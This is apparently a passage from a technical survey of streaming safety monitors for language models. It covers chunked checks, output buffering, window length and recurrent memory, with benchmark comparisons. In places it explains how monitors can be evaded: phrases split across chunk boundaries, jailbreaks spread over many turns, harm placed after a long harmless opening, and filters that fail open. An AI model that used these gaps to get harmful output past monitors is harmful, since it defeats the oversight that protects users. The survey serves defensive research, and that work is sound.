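Most of the loss on prefixes came from false alarms. The 7B model wrongly flagged 6.7% of benign answers when it read them whole and 36.8% when it read them as prefixes. It also caught more harmful answers on prefixes, 98.4% compared with 92.3%. Li and colleagues tuned the alarm rule for each model, and the 7B model produced these false alarms under the strictest rule they tried.

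Some increase in false alarms is unavoidable, because a monitor that classifies after every token has hundreds of chances to be wrong about each answer. But SCM-7B had just as many chances and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of benign answers. Architecture can't explain the difference, since both monitors are Qwen2.5 with a small head. The main cause must be training. The full-context model learned to score only the last token of a finished answer, so nothing in its training corrected its score at token 50, when a caution or refusal might still follow.

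SCM-7B also outscored the 7B model that read complete answers, by 97.45 to 92.75. This is weak evidence that reading prefixes can be better than reading the whole text, because the 1.5B model reached 98.19 on complete answers, so the 7B model's training had probably gone badly. At the two smaller sizes, SCM scored 0.1 and 0.3 points lower than the models that read complete answers.

On average, SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, which is about 75 words for a harmful answer of average length. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. Li and colleagues counted from the start of the answer, not from the onset of the harmful text, so these figures don't show how much harmful text got through.

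Losses were smaller in tests on other monitors. Wei and colleagues adapted several existing monitors to the same data, then scored each on its verdict at the end of the answer and on whether it raised an alarm at any of the checks made every ten tokens. On one benchmark, the F1 of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B fell from 93.41 on complete answers to 88.06 with the repeated checks, while that of Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B fell only from 93.38 to 92.78.

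Training on unfinished text may help only with the kind of unfinished text used in training. The *SentGuard* monitor was trained on prefixes that end at sentence boundaries. Its F1 still fell from 92.49 to 82.94 in the same test, possibly because checks every ten tokens often land in the middle of a sentence.

The size of the loss also depends on the text. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark of outputs in which the chatbot writes out its reasoning before the answer, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 45.39% of the safe outputs at some point, compared with 12.59% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. On four benchmarks of ordinary answers, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's false-alarm rate was 1.4 to 4.9 points higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B's. A chatbot's reasoning can discuss a harmful request at length before declining it, so a prefix may look much worse than the finished output.

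The generative version also caught more harmful answers early. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark that includes many attempts to trick the chatbot, it flagged 64.1% of harmful answers within the first sentence, while the streaming version flagged 33.8%. Its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 7.9% compared with 4.0%. An operator who can accept the re-reading and the extra false alarms might reasonably choose the generative version for ordinary answers.

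A monitor trained only on complete answers can raise an alarm too late as well as too early. When Yu and colleagues trained a monitor this way, it first flagged harmful WildGuardTest answers at sentence 8.87 on average. After they added unfinished answers to the training data, the average fell to 2.58. The comparison covers only whether and when the monitor detected harmful answers, not false alarms, so some of the gain could come from flagging more answers of every kind.

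### The current accuracy gap

Lenin and colleagues compared monitors on six benchmarks of chatbot answers. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which read complete answers, averaged an F1 of 83.57. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, which judged them token by token, averaged 80.98. HaloGuard 2.0 also judged token by token and averaged 83.63 with 0.8 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as either Qwen3Guard model.

The two Qwen monitors give a cleaner estimate of how much judging unfinished text lowers scores, because they are the same size and come from the same family. The gap between them is 2.6 points, close to the two-point average that Qwen reports across all its tests. It ranges from 0.6 points on BeaverTails, where more than half of the answers are unsafe, to 4.2 points on XSTest, which consists largely of safe answers to questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. On Qwen's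 own set of outputs with written-out reasoning, the streaming version scored higher, 85.4 to 84.0.

The wide gap on XSTest fits a criticism in *FreoStream* (2026), which argues that streaming monitors stop sensitive but harmless answers because they can't use the text still to come. It adds that the same lack of context makes them weaker against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. *NExT-Guard* (2026) instead attributes the problem to training, arguing that Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to react to the meanings of individual tokens. It proposes leaving a full-context monitor unchanged and tracking warning signs in its internal activity as the text arrives. If that works, a monitor trained on complete answers already holds much of the information needed to judge unfinished ones, even though its final verdicts on them are unreliable.

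HaloGuard's result suggests that a streaming monitor can match a full-context one on average, but its lead of 0.06 points doesn't show that it is better. Lenin and colleagues set its alarm thresholds on the same six benchmarks they used to test it. When they set the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the average was 83.3. They also designed some of the training data around errors that earlier versions had made on these benchmarks. They screened out copies of the test answers, but the monitor was still trained on the kinds of cases that the tests contain.

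Its average also depends heavily on two benchmarks, HarmBench and SafeRLHF, where it scored 96.4 and 81.7, compared with 86.7 and 69.8 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. On the other four, it averaged about 81, below Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B at 83.5 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B at 86.2. On WildGuardTest, it missed 30.1% of the harmful answers.

The full-context scores in this comparison apply only when the operator waits for the whole answer. An operator who calls Qwen3Guard-Gen every few tokens to react sooner should expect a score closer to the one in Wei and colleagues' test, where it dropped by more than five points and fell below the streaming version's.

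### How quickly Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts

Qwen tested the timing of its streaming monitor on two sets of outputs. In the 813 answers without reasoning, described earlier, the first flag fell in the marked sentence nearly 86% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the delay in tokens. In a 30-token sentence, flags on the first and last tokens both count as hits, though they are 0.58 seconds apart at 50 tokens a second. The other 14% could be early alarms, late alarms or misses, which affect users very differently.

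The other set contains 569 outputs in which the chatbot reasons before it answers. On these, Qwen reports that the monitor detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. Qwen doesn't make clear whether those tokens are counted from the beginning of the output or from the marked sentence. If they are counted from the beginning, the result depends partly on how early the harm appears. If they are counted from the marked sentence, then in about a third of cases the monitor took more than 128 tokens (2.56 seconds at 50 tokens a second) to raise an alarm, or never raised one.

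The drop from 86% to 66.8% doesn't measure how much reasoning text slows the monitor, because one percentage is based on sentences and the other on a fixed number of tokens. The Qwen team does say that reasoning text is harder to monitor because it is informal and loosely structured. Neither percentage accounts for false alarms.

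## Chunked inputs and held-back output

Many services run the monitor on each chunk of text as the answer is generated, rather than at every token. This takes far fewer calls, which saves the most compute for monitors that re-read the whole answer each time, and it gives the monitor more new text to check at each call. However, the monitor can't check a harmful token until its chunk is full.

### The wait for a full chunk

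Suppose the service calls the monitor after every *c* tokens. If the onset is the last token of a chunk, the check starts immediately. If it is the first token, another *c* − 1 tokens have to arrive. When the onset is equally likely to fall at any of the *c* positions, the average wait is

(0 + 1 + … + (*c* − 1)) ÷ *c* = (*c* − 1)/2 tokens

and the longest wait is *c* − 1. The next table applies this to the 600-token answer, which turns harmful at token 201 and arrives at 50 tokens a second. Computing time comes on top.

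| Chunk size | Wait for the onset at token 201 | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 23 tokens, 0.46 s | 15.5 tokens, 0.31 s | 31 tokens, 0.62 s |
| 128 | 55 tokens, 1.10 s | 63.5 tokens, 1.27 s | 127 tokens, 2.54 s |
| 256 | 55 tokens, 1.10 s | 127.5 tokens, 2.55 s | 255 tokens, 5.10 s |

Chunks of 128 and 256 tokens give the same wait for this answer because both have a boundary at token 256, so a single example is a poor basis for comparing chunk sizes. The average can also mislead because it assumes a random onset. Harm often starts early, as in Qwen's test answers, and an answer that is harmful from its first token always has the longest wait.

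Batching delays other kinds of monitoring in the same way. In a test, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that processing computer-security alerts every five minutes instead of immediately raised the median time to detection from 3 to 260 seconds and left recall unchanged.

### What a boundary can hide

Short chunks reduce the wait but can make the monitor less accurate. If the monitor reads only the current chunk, a boundary can split a dangerous instruction so that neither half looks harmful, as when "mix the bleach" ends one chunk and "with the ammonia" begins the next. A boundary can also cause a false alarm by separating "never" from "mix bleach with ammonia".

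Sometimes the meaning of the text so far depends on what comes next. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) gives an example from hand-written rules. A rule that looks for the whole word "cat" matches a text that currently ends in "cat", but stops matching if the next character is an "s". A learned monitor has the same difficulty with half-finished sentences.

To catch phrases split across two chunks, the system can overlap the chunks by carrying the last few tokens of each into the check on the next. A split phrase of *L* tokens has at most *L* − 1 tokens before the boundary, so an overlap of *L* − 1 tokens lets the next check cover the whole phrase, provided the phrase is no longer than a chunk. Overlap does not make the check run sooner. With 200-token chunks, a 10-token phrase that starts at token 192 ends at token 201, and the first check to cover all of it runs at token 400,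 4.16 seconds after the phrase began.

No fixed overlap works for every pattern. Frost proves this for hand-written rules by placing the start of a pattern in one chunk, then more filler than the overlap can hold, then the end of the pattern in a later chunk. When the end arrives, the overlap no longer includes the start. A monitor can still catch the pattern if it re-reads the whole answer or keeps a memory of what it has read.

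Overlap also can't show a monitor how an unfinished sentence ends, because it adds only earlier text. Waiting for later text can, but it adds delay. This tradeoff has been measured in speech recognition, where some systems transcribe audio one chunk at a time. In *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (2026), a model that transcribed short chunks without hearing what came next got 9.0% of words wrong. The error rate fell to 7.3% when the model waited for one more chunk and to 7.0% when it waited for two, compared with 5.5% when it had the complete recording. The first extra chunk therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and the second added little. Transcription errors differ from wrong safety verdicts, so the gains may differ in size for monitors.

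Another remedy is to end chunks where sentences end. This splits fewer phrases and leaves fewer meanings unclear, but the wait then depends on sentence length. The average wait is also longer than the average sentence length suggests, because a random onset is more likely to fall in a long sentence than in a short one. For example, if chunks alternate between 5 and 15 tokens, the average wait is 5.75 tokens, compared with 4.5 for uniform chunks of *c* = 10. The average wait is even longer if harm tends to begin at the start of a sentence.

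### Release before or after the check

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications, lets developers set the chunk size, the overlap, and whether output is checked before or after it is released. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives defaults of 200 tokens per chunk and 50 tokens of overlap. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400, so each later check reads 250 tokens, of which 200 are new.

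NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting made-up claims. It suggests 128 tokens for lower latency but warns that smaller chunks may miss violations that span a boundary. This advice is plausible, but NVIDIA gives no error rates for the different sizes. AWS's default interval is 50 characters, about a sixteenth of NVIDIA's default.

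In the running example, token 201 is the first token of NVIDIA's second chunk, so under the default setting the check must wait for another 199 tokens, or 3.98 seconds, the longest possible wait. By default, the toolkit also sends each chunk to the user before checking it, so all 200 harmful tokens in the second chunk reach the user before the check begins.

A developer can instead have the monitor check each chunk before the user sees it, so that the user sees none of a harmful chunk that the monitor catches. But the first words then appear only after the chatbot has written 200 tokens and the monitor has cleared them. If the writing takes 4 seconds and the check takes 0.1 seconds, the user waits 4.1 seconds for the first words.

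Of NVIDIA's two sample configurations, the one that reacts later can expose the user to less harmful text. The "low-latency" configuration uses 50-token chunks and releases text before checking it. In the running example, its check starts 0.98 seconds after the onset, when it has already released 50 harmful tokens. The "safety-first" configuration uses 300-token chunks and checks them before release. Its check starts 1.98 seconds after the onset, but if it succeeds, the user sees no harmful tokens. This configuration also makes the user wait 6.1 seconds for the first words of every answer.

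Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, like Amazon's, checks output before releasing it by default. As of 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* also offered approved customers an asynchronous option that sends tokens immediately. Microsoft guaranteed that the signal to stop would come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens of English, or 5 seconds at the example's speed. The guarantee doesn't cover violations that the filter fails to recognise.

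Releasing text before scanning it also rules out some gentler responses. AWS's asynchronous mode does not support masking sensitive information, such as replacing a phone number with a placeholder. The user may already have the number by the time the scan finds it.

### Checking one sentence while the chatbot writes the next

Yu and colleagues designed their monitor, SentGuard, to check text before users see it, with little added delay. The service holds tokens in a hidden buffer until a punctuation mark completes a chunk. SentGuard then checks the user's question and the answer so far while the chatbot generates the next chunk. If SentGuard classifies the text as safe, the service shows the chunk just checked. Otherwise, the service can stop the answer or replace the rest.

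The "sentences" in this design are short because a comma ends a chunk, as a full stop does. The rule has no exception for abbreviations or decimals, so it would split "3.5 grams" in two.

The average test answer, as noted earlier, has 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the chatbot pauses for all 16 checks, the answer finishes 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds late. If the checks run while the chatbot writes, a check adds delay only when it takes longer than writing the next chunk. The last check always adds its full time, because the chatbot has nothing left to write. For *M* chunks with an average of *n* tokens each, a check time of *D* seconds and a speed of *v* tokens a second, the formula is

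added time = (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *n*/*v*) + *D*

At 160 tokens a second, the chatbot takes 62.5 milliseconds to write 10 tokens. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so the first 15 finish while the chatbot is still writing and add no delay. The total added delay is therefore 36 milliseconds, the same as for a single check at the end of the answer. The checks keep up as long as the chatbot writes no faster than about 278 tokens a second (10 ÷ 0.036).

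Yu and colleagues calculated the delay for five speeds from 20 to 320 tokens a second, and only the fastest exceeds this limit. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds to write, so each check overruns by 4.75 milliseconds. They report a total delay of 102.5 milliseconds, although their formula gives 107.25.

Once checks fall behind, the delay grows with the length of the answer. At 320 tokens a second, an answer ten times as long would finish about 790 milliseconds late. If the service released text before checking it, the same backlog would let more harmful text through. SentGuard re-reads the whole answer at each call, so a service could catch up by skipping a check and letting the next one cover both chunks.

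These calculations use averages, but live traffic varies. Even at a modest 80 tokens a second, a model writes a two-token chunk such as "However," in 25 milliseconds, which is too little time for the check on the previous chunk to finish.

The 36 milliseconds is also just the delay in finishing the answer. Most words are delayed longer, because the first token of a 10-token chunk waits for nine more tokens and then for the check. At 50 tokens a second, that wait is 216 milliseconds, which a reader would probably notice only at the start of the answer.

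A service that holds text back needs a rule for checks that never finish. Under Microsoft's rule, if the filter was down or too slow, the request completed without filtering, and the developer had to look for an error message in the response to find out. This keeps the application working during an outage, but it removes the protection that holding text back should provide.

### How early SentGuard raises alarms

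To train and test SentGuard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of about 61,500 complete and partial conversations covering eight categories of harm. Each unsafe training answer has a label on its first unsafe sentence. Yu and colleagues cut these answers at points before that sentence to make safe examples and at points shortly after it to make unsafe ones, so that the monitor could learn where an answer turns harmful. The test set, the benchmark of written-out reasoning mentioned earlier, has 1,200 complete conversations.

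Averaged over StreamSafe and four other benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two chunks, or roughly 20 tokens. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers. On StreamSafe alone, it flagged 89.75% of unsafe answers within two chunks, compared with 36.94% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard had an advantage there because it was trained on other conversations from the same collection. Yu and colleagues also counted its "uncertain" verdicts as alarms, which makes detection earlier but increases false alarms.

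Yu and colleagues counted chunks from the start of the answer, so these results don't measure reaction latency. Labels for the earliest unsafe sentence, like those in the training data, would make it possible to count from that sentence instead.

### How much text to hold back

SentGuard's service holds back whole chunks. A service can instead hold back a fixed number of tokens, *b*, so the user's screen stays *b* tokens behind the chatbot. The alarm comes no earlier, but less harmful text has reached the user by then.

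Suppose the monitor needs *w* more tokens after the onset and then *t* seconds to compute its verdict and stop the answer. At *v* tokens a second, the chatbot has written *w* + *vt* + 1 harmful tokens by then, including the onset itself. The user has seen

exposure = max(0, *w* + *vt* + 1 − *b*) tokens

With 32-token chunks in the running example, *w* is 23, and the chatbot writes another 5 tokens during the 0.1 seconds of computing. It has written 29 harmful tokens by the time the alarm comes. A buffer of 20 tokens lets 9 of them through, and a buffer of 29 hides them all. The reaction latency is 0.56 seconds with either buffer.

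A buffer that works for any onset has to allow for the longest wait. Setting *w* to *c* − 1 gives

*b* = *c* + *vt*

At the example's speed, this is 37 tokens for 32-token chunks, 133 for 128-token chunks and 261 for 256-token chunks, which delays the text by 0.74, 2.66 and 5.22 seconds respectively. When the answer ends, the service can release the rest of the buffer as soon as it passes the last check, so the answer finishes only 0.1 seconds late.

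This calculation assumes that the monitor recognises the harm at the first check that includes it. If it needs a second check, the buffer has to hold another chunk, so with 32-token chunks it must hold 69 tokens instead of 37. Systems that release each chunk as soon as it passes have the same weakness, because if the first harmful chunk seems harmless on its own, the user receives it before the next check flags the harm.

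When a monitor checks each chunk of output before release, harmful content reaches the viewer only if the monitor wrongly clears it. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a model that generates video in chunks and normally releases each one immediately. On 70 human-labelled streams, the model released an average of 48.6 frames after the harm began. When a video-language model checked every chunk before release, the average fell to 1.2 frames, all from chunks it had wrongly cleared.

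Checking output before releasing it can delay it by as little as one chunk. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (Freeman, 2025) describes a filter that removes flashing lights from live video for photosensitive viewers. The filter delayed the video by one group of pictures, a short run of frames that are compressed together. Cao and colleagues reduced the delay further by holding only the chunks that a monitor using less compute had marked as suspicious. This added an average of 0.14 seconds to a harmless seven-chunk stream, but it let 3.1 frames through instead of 1.2.

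### Agent actions

Holding text back adds little delay when the chatbot can keep writing during the check. An agent usually can't keep working during a check, because it needs the result of one action to choose the next. A check before each action therefore adds its full time to the task, as in SentGuard's calculation for the case where generation pauses.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured this delay for an agent that took 3.75 seconds per step. The paper's own monitor, which writes a reason for its verdict and can ask the user a question, took 1.57 seconds per check. Llama Guard 3, which gives only a safe or unsafe verdict, took 0.15 seconds. Over a 20-step task that takes 75 seconds without a monitor, the paper's monitor would add about 31 seconds and Llama Guard 3 would add about 3.

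Anthropic accepts this kind of delay in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent has to try a different approach. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the mode had become the default by August 2026. A slow classifier makes the agent wait, but the slowness doesn't let a harmful action through.

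*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) avoids the accumulated delay by checking once, just before the agent sends its final reply. This can keep harmful text from the user, but it can't undo actions the agent's tools have already taken, such as deleting a database or emailing customer records to an outsider.

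## What the monitor can see: fixed windows and recurrent memory

Chunk size sets how often a monitor runs, but how far back it can look each time is a separate choice. NVIDIA's default settings check 250 tokens of text every 200 tokens. SentGuard runs about every 10 tokens and re-reads the whole answer so far. A small classifier attached to a robot's controller might run at every step and receive only that step. Running a monitor more often shortens the wait for a chunk to fill, but it doesn't help if the evidence lies outside the monitor's input.

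The simplest way to limit the input is a window, a fixed number of the most recent tokens, packets or conversation turns. A window keeps the amount of computation per check constant however long the stream runs, but its length affects both what the monitor can detect and how soon.

### Windows that are too short

Suppose a user spreads a dangerous request over six messages, each of which looks harmless alone. A monitor with a five-message window never sees all six together, because the first has dropped out by the time the sixth arrives. It can raise an alarm only if five or fewer of them provide enough evidence. Splitting the conversation into chunks with a fixed overlap has the same limit.

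A monitor with a fixed window can also miss an anomaly because it lasts longer than the window. *CroTad* (2025), which detects abnormal travel routes, tested its window by joining several stretches of ordinary travel into one artificial trip and labelling the first stretch normal and the rest anomalous. The detector's F1 dropped sharply once each stretch was longer than the window. A likely reason is that only the joins looked unusual, and once the window had moved past a join, it contained only ordinary travel.

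### Windows that are too long

A longer window holds more evidence, but a monitor that averages over the window takes longer to register a new problem. Suppose a monitor correctly labels every token as harmful or harmless and raises an alarm when a quarter of a 256-token window is harmful. It can't raise the alarm until the 64th harmful token, which in the running example is token 264, 1.26 seconds after the onset. A harmful passage of 63 tokens would raise no alarm. With a 32-token window, eight harmful tokens are enough, but an imperfect monitor could also raise a false alarm by mislabeling eight harmless ones.

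Real scores are rarely all-or-nothing. If harmless tokens score *a* on average, harmful ones score *b*, the window holds *W* tokens and the threshold is *θ*, then

harmful tokens needed = *W* × (*θ* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.6 and *θ* = 0.25, a 256-token window needs 77 harmful tokens.

When a monitor averages over the whole answer, its delay depends on how much harmless text came first. If a quarter of the text so far must be harmful before the monitor reacts, then *s* harmless tokens have to be followed by *s*/3 harmful ones. That is 67 tokens in the running example, and 334 if the harm begins after 1,000 harmless tokens.

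Using the highest score instead of the average removes this wait. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) applies this to probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they monitor. One design uses the score of the single highest-scoring token, and another uses the highest weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens. Harmless text elsewhere can't lower either score, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token text would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time and a 10,000-token text about 9.5% of the time.

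### Attention over long text

Attention also computes an average, but its weights depend on the content, so a few relevant tokens can outweigh hundreds of irrelevant ones. Suppose one harmful token matches the query with a score of *m*, and *n* other tokens match with a score of 0. The harmful token's weight is

*e*ᵐ ÷ (*e*ᵐ + *n*)

With *m* = 5 and 255 other tokens, the weight is 0.37, compared with 0.004 in a plain average. With 4,095 other tokens, it falls to 0.035. For the weight to be one half, *m* must equal the natural logarithm of *n*, which is 5.5 for 255 other tokens and 8.3 for 4,095. Attention therefore dilutes a matching token much less than averaging does, but a longer text still requires a stronger match to keep the same weight.

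*LongGuard* (2026) found this kind of dilution in six safety monitors that use full attention. As the researchers surrounded an unsafe passage with more harmless text, the passage received a smaller share of the attention behind the verdict. In a version of the test that repeated the unsafe passage, the share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone didn't cause the drop.

Attention also takes more computation as the text grows, because the monitor compares each new token with every earlier one. A 600-token text takes about 180,000 comparisons per layer, and a 6,000-token text takes about 18 million. With caching, the monitor doesn't have to recompute old keys and values, but it has to store them for every conversation it is following. When they fill the graphics processor's memory, new conversations have to wait.

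### Recurrent memory

A recurrent monitor stores a fixed-size state instead of the earlier text. For each new input *x*ₜ, it computes

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *h* is the state and *f* is a learned function. It can then discard the input. The ten-thousandth token takes as much computation as the tenth, and the state takes no more storage. But everything the monitor retains about the past has to fit into the same set of numbers, so new information gradually displaces old.

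The simplest example is a single number that decays at a fixed rate:

*s*ₜ = *λs*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *λ*)*x*ₜ

After *k* more steps, an input has *λ*ᵏ of its original effect. Its half-life is the *k* at which *λ*ᵏ = 0.5, or ln 0.5 ÷ ln *λ*. In the next table, *x* is 0 for harmless tokens and 1 for harmful ones, and the alarm threshold is 0.25.

| *λ* | Half-life | Effect left after 200 tokens | Harmful tokens needed for an alarm |
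|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 tokens | almost none | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 tokens | 13% | 29 |
| 0.999 | 693 tokens | 82% | 288 |

When a recurrent monitor forgets at a fixed rate, that rate determines both how long its state retains an early warning and how slowly it responds to a new one. Gated recurrent networks reduce this tradeoff by recomputing the rate at each step.

### A recurrent monitor for conversations

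Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built a recurrent monitor for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. It processes the user's messages one at a time. A BERT encoder first turns each message into a list of 1,024 numbers, *e*ₜ, with extra weight on the words most relevant to the safety policy. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then updates a state of 2,048 numbers in each of its three layers:

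*z*ₜ = σ(*W*₁*e*ₜ + *U*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₁)

*r*ₜ = σ(*W*₂*e*ₜ + *U*₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂)

*c*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃*e*ₜ + *U*₃(*r*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁) + *b*₃)

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ

The *W*s, *U*s and *b*s are learned weights, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The candidate *c*ₜ is a proposed new state, and the reset gate *r*ₜ controls how much of the old state goes into it. The update gate *z*ₜ controls how much of the candidate replaces the old state. An entry has a half-life of 69 turns if *z*ₜ stays at 0.01, but a single message replaces nine-tenths of the entry if *z*ₜ rises to 0.9. The network can therefore retain an early warning through a long stretch of small talk and still change quickly when a blatant message arrives.

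The final classifier receives the state and the current message's *e*ₜ side by side, so a blatant message can trigger an alarm even if the state has barely changed.

Albrethsen and colleagues tested the monitor on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, with a median of seven turns, and 800 harmless conversations, with a median of four. Some of the results were:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Mean turns to detection | Computing time per turn |
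|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 6.09 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.12 | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 8.00 | 77 ms |

Qwen3Guard-Gen looks fastest when latency is measured in turns, but it missed almost two-thirds of the jailbreaks. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that it mainly caught obvious ones, which lowered its average. The numbers fit that explanation. DeepContext caught about 174 jailbreaks and Qwen3Guard-Gen about 76. If DeepContext caught those same 76 as quickly as Qwen3Guard-Gen did, and took an average of 5.1 turns to catch the other 98, its overall average would still be 4.24 turns. DeepContext also raised more false alarms. Its precision implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations, compared with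 1.8% for Qwen3Guard-Gen.

The computing time of 19 milliseconds has little effect on reaction latency here, because users take seconds or minutes to write each message. Needing one more turn delays the reaction by far more than the 45-millisecond difference between DeepContext and Qwen3Guard-Gen. But the low computing time makes the monitor cheap to run. It was just as fast on a T4, a much smaller graphics processor than the A100 used for the main test, and took 474 milliseconds without a graphics processor.

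The turn counts start from the beginning of the conversation, so they don't measure the delay from onset. The onset is hard to define for this kind of jailbreak because each early message may be harmless on its own.

The results also don't show how much of DeepContext's advantage comes from its memory. The monitor had its own training set of 437,058 conversations, which included other examples from three of the test's sources. A version without the GRU, trained on the same data, would separate the effect of memory from that of training, but Albrethsen and colleagues don't report one.

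They did test window length on four other monitors, giving each the whole conversation and then only the last five turns. With the shorter window, F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51 for Llama Guard 4, from 0.58 to 0.65 for GPT-5 nano and from 0.65 to 0.67 for Granite Guardian. It stayed at 0.51 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. None of the four benefited from the extra history, which is consistent with dilution. However, five turns cover most of a typical seven-turn jailbreak, and a user could defeat the same window by spreading the request over 20 turns.

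In one test, a recurrent model's error rose only slightly on conversations longer than those in its training data. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a paper on choosing which language model should answer a user, compared two predictors of answer quality, both trained on conversations of two to four turns. The recurrent predictor's squared error was 0.092 on short conversations and 0.098 on those of eight or more turns. The error of a BERT model that read the full history rose from 0.086 to 0.183. Predicting answer quality is a different task from detecting harm, so a recurrent safety monitor's error might rise more on long conversations.

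The state can also consist of quantities a person can interpret. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far a conversation has drifted in meaning, what it has disclosed and how much the chatbot's refusals have softened. An operator could inspect these to see why an alarm went off, which is much harder with 2,048 unlabelled numbers.

### Combining recurrence and attention

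HaloGuard 2.0, the streaming monitor from Lenin and colleagues, uses both kinds of memory. Of its 24 layers, 18 are recurrent and compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. The other 6 use full attention and can retrieve a specific earlier phrase. If the layers are otherwise similar, the cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would with 24 attention layers.

As reported earlier, time per step stayed nearly constant from 128 to 1,024 tokens into an answer, but those inputs reached only about 1,536 tokens, including the prompt and the policy text. At that length, launch overhead could hide any growth in attention time. The measurement is therefore weak evidence for how time per step behaves at 30,000 tokens, where recurrent layers should help most.

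A recurrent state also carries over information from earlier input, even when it is irrelevant. Engineers often pack several short training examples into one sequence to save computation. Attention layers can keep the examples separate, but Lenin and colleagues found that the recurrent state carried over from one example to the next. In a small two-layer test, the same example produced hidden states that differed by up to 0.23 depending on what came before it, so the team trained without packing. For the same reason, a live service has to reset the state between conversations.

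HaloGuard's training inputs were at most 2,048 tokens long. For longer answers, Lenin and colleagues score one window at the start and another at the end, and keep the higher score wherever the two overlap. If they scored only the first window, a user could hide harmful text behind a long harmless opening.

The second window improves coverage but reacts late. Suppose a chatbot writes a 4,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second, and the harm begins at token 2,100. Even if the prompt took up no room, the first window would stop at token 2,048. The service can't place the second window until the answer ends, 38 seconds after the harm begins. The streaming monitor is therefore as slow as a full-context one for harm that begins after the first window. If an answer is longer than about 4,096 tokens, neither window covers its middle. In a 5,000-token answer, this gap runs from token 2,049 to token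 2,952.

A service could react sooner by restarting the monitor during the answer. Each time, it would have to build a new state from recent text, because it can't slide the window forward by removing the oldest tokens from a recurrent state. If the monitor re-read the latest 1,024 tokens after every 512 new ones, its input would stay under 2,048 tokens as long as the prompt was short, but it would process about three times as many tokens as it would without restarts.

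### Memory built on the chatbot's activations

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a recurrent memory to the chatbot itself. At each token, its 20-million-parameter module compresses the chatbot's hidden state, updates a gated memory with nearly the same equations as DeepContext's, and computes a risk score. The update gate overwrites much of the memory when the evidence is strong and little of it when the evidence is weak. Processing a long prompt one token at a time would be slow, so the module condenses the prompt with attention and uses the result as its starting state.

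The module adds only 0.42 milliseconds per token because the chatbot has already done most of the computation. Generating 1,024 tokens from a 1,000-token prompt took 23.10 seconds with the module and 22.68 seconds without it.

Kelp also includes a step meant to anticipate rising risk. After each update, it moves the memory slightly further in the same direction. In live use, the extra movement is about 0.05% (1/2048) of the change, too small to trigger an alarm noticeably earlier.

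Memory has a larger effect. Li and colleagues compared a monitor that has it with a small classifier that reads only the newest token's hidden state, using the same data and training schedule. On WildGuard, memory raised the F1 of the final verdict from 0.24 to 0.84. But when an alarm at any token counted as a verdict, as it would in live use, memory raised F1 only from 0.50 to 0.51. This live F1 reached 0.83 after they also changed the training objective to suit unfinished answers. On another dataset, S-Eval, memory alone raised the live F1 from 0.78 to 0.90.

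These gains probably overstate the value of memory, since an F1 of 0.24 suggests that the simpler classifier was poorly trained. That classifier also had some information about earlier tokens, because the chatbot's attention had already mixed it into the newest hidden state. The comparison doesn't include how soon either version raised an alarm.

### Seeing the user's request

A monitor may also need the user's request as input, because the same words can be safe in one conversation and harmful in another. Lenin and colleagues give the example "Sure, here is the recipe". A monitor that receives only the answer has to wait for the recipe, while one that also receives the request may have enough evidence at the opening words.

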